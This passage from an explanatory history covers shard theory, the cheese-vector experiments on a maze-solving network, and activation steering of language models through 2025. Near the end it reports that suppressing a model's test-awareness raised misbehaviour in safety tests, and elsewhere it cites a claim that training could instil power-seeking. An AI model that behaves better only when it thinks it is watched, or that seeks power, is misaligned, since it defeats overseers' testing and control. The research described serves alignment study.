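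Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a model would predict the mouse's behaviour well in detail, but they thought it deserved a fair test. They also noted that their statistics from decision squares cannot distinguish an agent whose goals change as it moves from one with a single, oddly shaped utility function, because they record only one choice per maze. Vector fields cover every square, so they could show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the priorities do change, but did not demonstrate it.

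Shard theory's advantage is therefore mainly its simplicity. A utility function can fit almost any behaviour if it is made complicated enough. Shard theory has a similar weakness, since it does not specify in advance how quickly a shard's influence should fade as the context changes. For example, the group used the theory to predict the effect of the fourth factor, got the sign wrong, and later set the factor aside.

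### Would a stronger learner just find the cheese?

A commenter on the April analysis thought the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The commenter predicted that as an agent's performance improves, describing it as a plain cheese-finder becomes simpler and more accurate than describing it as a set of shards, and proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of its environment along with the network that chooses actions.

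The commenter would have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in new ones, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Turner also expected the cheese vector to work on such an agent, and thought there was a good chance that researchers could redirect the agent by editing its activations. No result of this experiment is known.

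Turner disagreed that the network was weak, and pointed out that a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had matched its near-perfect record in training. Networks Mini retrained behaved similarly. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, although that region covers the whole maze in many cases. Turner also thought that a convolutional network would struggle to learn an explicit search procedure without large changes to its design.

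Another participant thought the simplicity of the training task was a more likely cause than the size of the network. The first commenter agreed, and predicted that the mouse would nearly always find the cheese if training had also placed it in the bottom-right corner, or on 25 random squares across the maze. Turner expected many small changes to training to leave the behaviour unchanged, but accepted that the 25 scattered squares might well produce something closer to a cheese-seeking goal that works everywhere. The first commenter also guessed that the 15 by 15 network would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner confirmed this with a graph from Langosco and colleagues.

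So the conflict between cheese and corner depends heavily on a narrow range of training mazes. This is compatible with shard theory, in which goals reflect the situations where an agent earned reward. But this dependence also makes the maze network a poor guide to agents with broader training. Turner argued that even GPT-4, a language model, is better described as having shards than as pursuing consequences, and offered to bet on the general claim. Turner also said that an agent made of shards can weigh the consequences of its actions, as long as it does not run a separate search for the best way to meet one fixed objective. This qualification narrows the disagreement and makes it harder to settle by watching what an agent does.

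### Where the cheese has an influence

In September 2024, Alejandro Aristizabal published experiments on the same network, testing whether the mouse responds to cheese only when the cheese is close. Aristizabal removed all the walls from a 15 by 15 maze and drew vector fields with and without cheese. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top right only near the edges and corners, and showed no consistent direction in the middle. Wherever Aristizabal put the cheese, it changed the arrows nearby but hardly affected those farther away.

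Probes trained on the activations could detect whether the maze contained cheese at almost every layer, usually with perfect accuracy. Aristizabal had expected the later layers to lose information about distant cheese. At the layer Turner's group had edited, a probe could detect the cheese from a single activation. Accuracy dropped to 90% only at the final output.

Aristizabal placed cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed the network's activations at each step. The early layers changed by about the same small amount at any distance, so the network detects cheese throughout the maze. The later layers changed most when the mouse was next to the cheese, and much less once it was about four squares away diagonally.

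That fits the claim that context activates goals, but an agent with a steep discount on future reward would also respond less to distant cheese. Aristizabal also took the result to support the group's finding about straight-line distance, but it cannot, because straight-line and path distance are almost interchangeable without walls and exactly proportional along a diagonal. Aristizabal acknowledged that the experiments show correlations rather than causes, and that open mazes are very different from the network's training mazes. The abrupt fading also fits poorly with the smooth effect of distance that Grietzer and Turner reported, though the missing walls may explain the difference.

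### Shard theory since the maze study

Turner wrote that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, and that it made informal predictions but was not yet ready to make precise ones. Turner later gave further theoretical work, including work on shard theory, a low priority and preferred to get results from experiments.

Turner was still using these ideas in November 2024, arguing that training AI systems to complete tasks could reinforce subshards that favour gaining power, and that the systems might then seek power for its own sake. When a critic objected that this put small agents with desires inside a larger one, Turner replied that subshards are not agents, that they carry out pieces of an algorithm, and that the desire belongs to the whole system. MATS's *Team Shard*, which describes Turner's current mentoring stream, lists shard theory among Turner's past work and says the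 current focus is "training invariants into model behavior". It also invites applicants to give the theory a firmer mathematical basis.

A more recent critic accepted that shard theory describes today's language models fairly well, but doubted that it would continue to, because more intelligent systems may reflect on their conflicting goals and settle on one, or learn to pursue reward itself. Another participant noted that a 2022 summary of shard theory already included the claim that the more agent-like shards would take control, and was unsure whether the critic's point counted against the theory. If shard theory predicts both an agent with competing goals and a later agent with one dominant goal, researchers testing it need to specify beforehand when the change should happen. The maze study cannot provide such a test because it examined networks that had finished training.

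## How did the cheese vector lead to steering language models, and how has steering fared since?

The cheese vector was Turner's first idea for studying the maze network, in January 2023, before the group knew about channel 55. Other researchers' work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired it. By May the group was doing the same kind of arithmetic with pairs of words in a language model. Many researchers now steer models this way, although ordinary prompting often works better.

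### Subtracting the cheese

Turner, Mini and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary network that has only two activations at the layer in question. With cheese in the maze, the activations are (1, 3). In the same maze without cheese, they are (0, 2). The cheese vector is the difference:

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

Suppose the mouse later stands on another square, with the cheese still in the maze, and the layer's activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the forward pass continues from those values. The real vector has one number for each activation in that layer.

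Subtracting the vector has to work when the mouse is at the start square. The group recorded activations with and without the cheese there, so subtracting the difference from the activations with cheese gives the activations without it, and the network acts as if there were no cheese. But the activations also depend on where the mouse is, and the group used the start-square vector everywhere in the maze. That can work only if the cheese contributes roughly the same amount to the activations wherever the mouse is, which is plausible because the network's filters are local.

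The group tested the vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting it cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

At first the group thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location, while adding it only strengthens a signal that is already clear. If so, a vector should transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place, and it did. It often worked even when the cheese was up to two squares away horizontally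 and vertically.

The group also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The resulting vector fields were practically identical in some mazes and differed somewhat in others, so subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese, but not perfectly.

One reader noted that subtracting the vector from the input image would erase the cheese, and expected subtraction to work at later layers too, up to the point where the network starts planning its moves. Turner recalled trying every layer and getting good results at only one, but had not checked recently. If that is right, the poor results at the earliest layers are puzzling, because those layers have had little chance to mix the cheese with the rest of the maze.

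### The top-right vector and a larger conjecture

A teammate objected that if this kind of editing worked in general, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January and gave the next attempt a 30% chance of success. That attempt used Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the corner of the grid. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the edited maze.

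Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner in several mazes, including one where it normally stops well short. Subtracting it had no effect. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which surprised the group. (The formula that Mini and colleagues give in the October paper subtracts the two mazes in the opposite order and removes the cheese from one of them, which is probably a slip.)

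The cheese vector also worked in the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, except the one that never goes out of its way for cheese. The result was ambiguous for the network trained with cheese in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, which rarely seeks cheese elsewhere. Turner had given an 80% chance that the method would work in at least seven of the fourteen networks.

The cheese vector led Turner to propose the algebraic value-editing conjecture, the idea that simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change properties of a model that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, researchers could record a language model's activations on a prompt that invites nice replies and on one that does not, then add the difference to later forward passes. To reduce deception, they would look for two situations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons about deceiving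 someone, then subtract the difference in activations.

Turner initially estimated a 60% probability that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% on 4 March 2023, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after further results and some reading of related work. Turner was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture and treated the reliability of such edits as a separate question.

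The maze results alone only weakly support a claim about values. One vector mostly hides an object, and the other may imitate an open path, so both could work by changing what the network detects. The group drew on shard theory to argue that such edits could do more. If an agent's situation determines which of its goals are active, then its activations, which represent the situation, should also determine the active goals. Editing the activations could strengthen a goal the network already had, but would probably not supply a new one. Turner saw that the hard part would be finding two inputs that differ in the right way.

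### "Love" minus "Hate"

The group published its first language-model results in May 2023, using GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) formally presents the method as activation addition, or ActAdd. This is the *Activation Addition* paper under its current title, and the group later extended it with tests on newer models.

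GPT-2-XL splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 activations, and each of its 48 layers reads these lists and adds to them. To make the model continue "I hate you because" in a loving way, the group did the following:

1. Choose a pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before layer 6.
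3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position, and multiply the result by a coefficient of 5.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because", pause before layer 6, add the result to the activations at the front of the text, and let the model continue.

The new activations are h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h comes from the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ come from the pair, and c is the coefficient. Both prompts in the pair begin with the same marker token, so h₊ − h₋ is zero there and the edit starts at the word "I".

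Steering changed the model's continuation of the sentence from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The group picked each published example from about three attempts, so the examples look slightly better than typical results.

Adding "Love" without subtracting anything worked poorly, even with a coefficient of 10. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the text angrier, but the same words in lower case had little effect. Random vectors as large as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector barely changed the output, whereas random numbers had wrecked the maze network's behaviour. GPT-2-XL therefore tolerates a good deal of noise, and the steering vectors must be acting through directions the model uses.

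The group tested whether the method does more than add a word to the prompt by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. Adding a "weddings" vector before layer 16 multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, so the word improved the model's predictions about weddings but worsened those about shipping. However, the group acknowledged that nobody would write a prompt that way. An instruction to talk about weddings would be a fairer comparison.

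### How well activation addition worked

Turner and colleagues got GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs by steering at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect was smaller for a range of other topics, where a single-word vector made the output relevant 5% to 20% more often, and steering failed for "art".

They also tested whether steering could make text less toxic, using 1,000 prompts known for drawing toxic replies. They ran the test on OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the newer LLaMA-3, with 8 billion. Lower scores are better for toxicity and disfluency, and a higher relevance score means the text stays closer to the prompt.

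| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering reduced OPT's toxicity by about 16%, but made its text noticeably less fluent. On LLaMA-3, which was already less toxic, the reduction was only about 5%, with little loss of fluency. Activation addition gave the lowest toxicity of the methods tested on OPT, which included prompting. The prompting result is a poor guide to current models, however, because OPT was not trained to follow instructions. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning (further training of the model) because they wanted to compare methods that need little training.

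Some attempts failed. The group spent about an hour looking for a "speak French" vector, but subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English sentences about an imaginary animal called an "appel". A reader later steered a smaller version of GPT-2 into producing something like French, but found that the model wrote terrible French even when prompted in it. GPT-2's weak French may explain part of the failure. The group also tried to add a conditional instruction, such as following the word "goose" with a special phrase, but the steered text turned to nonsense.

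### Mini's part in the language-model work

The May 2023 post credits Turner with the idea for activation additions and with leading the team. MacDiarmid wrote code and produced quantitative results, Lisa Thiergart studied where in the text to add a vector, and Udell wrote much of the post. Mini provided computing infrastructure and code for working with OpenAI's models, and ran experiments that were left out of the post, using Vicuna-13B, a larger language model, and the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's developing prediction at each layer. The announcement of the paper that September describes five people's roles but not Mini's, although Mini is a co-author.

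Mini used the tuned lens to tackle a puzzle from the May results. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector still gave readable text with a coefficient of 2,000, which should have swamped everything else in the model. Mini's explanation starts from the fact that GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. The layer's output is therefore of ordinary size, and adding it to a gigantic vector hardly changes the total. After the final rescaling, the result is almost the same as if the steering vector had been there alone:

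rescale(2,000 × vector + small changes) ≈ rescale(vector)

The tuned lens supported this. At the positions Mini had edited, the model's prediction barely changed after layer 20, where the vector was added. Other positions receive information only from the rescaled activations, so the enormous size is not passed on to them. This explains why a larger coefficient eventually stops making a difference, but not why a wedding vector with a coefficient of only 100 broke the model's grammar.

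Mini had thought of saving this explanation for a follow-up, and on 1 July 2023 published a short post called *GPT2 Steering & The Tuned Lens*. Later that month, Mini and others posted a list of open problems in activation engineering, the group's name for steering models by changing their activations.

### Who invented steering vectors?

Researchers did arithmetic on networks' internal values long before the maze study. Work in 2013 showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to that of "queen". In 2016, an image researcher made faces in images smile by adding a "smile vector", the average vector for smiling faces minus the average for other faces.

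Nishant Subramani and colleagues found the first steering vectors for language models in 2022. These vectors made a small version of GPT-2 produce chosen sentences, and adding and subtracting them could change the sentiment of text. The researchers found each vector by optimisation, adjusting it repeatedly until the model produced the right sentence. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from them. Activation addition replaced the optimisation with two forward passes, so a researcher could try a new idea in minutes.

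Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method to make a model more truthful, and published it a few weeks after the May post. They used trained probes to choose which parts of the model to edit, and needed dozens of examples, while activation addition needs as few as two. Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published representation engineering, a broader collection of ways to read and change a model's internal representations.

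In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified an internal feature. Turner then argued that the maze and GPT-2 papers deserved more credit for the growth of activation engineering, and pointed to the 60% estimate recorded when the cheese vector had worked in only a few mazes. Turner has a good claim to credit for the simple recipe and for seeing early how widely it might apply. But others had already steered language models with vectors, and Li and colleagues would probably have drawn attention to the approach anyway.

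### Steering since 2023

Nina Rimsky, Turner and others introduced contrastive activation addition in December 2023. It averages the difference in activations over many pairs of examples. A vector from a single pair also captures accidental differences between the two prompts, and averaging reduces these.

Researchers have also looked for useful vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a researcher trained vectors on a single arithmetic prompt in Qwen-1.8B, a small language model. One vector made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. People can also ask a model to reason step by step, so the method's main advantage is that it can find behaviours nobody specified. The method also detected backdoors, hidden behaviours that the researcher had trained into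 the model.

Steering has proved less dependable across models. In 2025 tests on models that earlier studies had not covered, how well several methods worked varied greatly. Two of these methods, function vectors and task vectors, take a model's activations as it processes examples of a task and insert them when it has no examples. Their success varied widely between model families and sizes, so a good result on one model is limited evidence that a method will work on another.

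*AXBENCH* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The models had to work a given concept into long answers, which another language model graded. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of the methods that edit activations. Simple difference vectors were much better at detecting a concept in a text than at making a model write about it.

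Turner had a similar experience at Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he and Mark Kurzeja reported that trained steering vectors had raised an early Gemini 1.5 model's score on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. They ended the project because prompting worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the vectors no longer beat it. As models get better at following instructions, steering needs to do something that prompting can't to remain useful.

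One such use is controlling what a model picks up during training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described persona vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They computed each vector by taking the model's average activations under prompts that encourage a trait and subtracting those under prompts that discourage it, much as Turner had proposed for niceness. Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model weakened the trait but also reduced the model's general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Because the vector already pushed the model towards the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the model behaved better once the researchers removed the vector. They could also use the vectors to flag training data likely to produce a trait.

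Anthropic has also used steering in safety testing. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may make them behave better. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, they suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, and misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. A prompt is a poor substitute for steering in this case, because telling a model that it is not being tested may make the situation look like a test.
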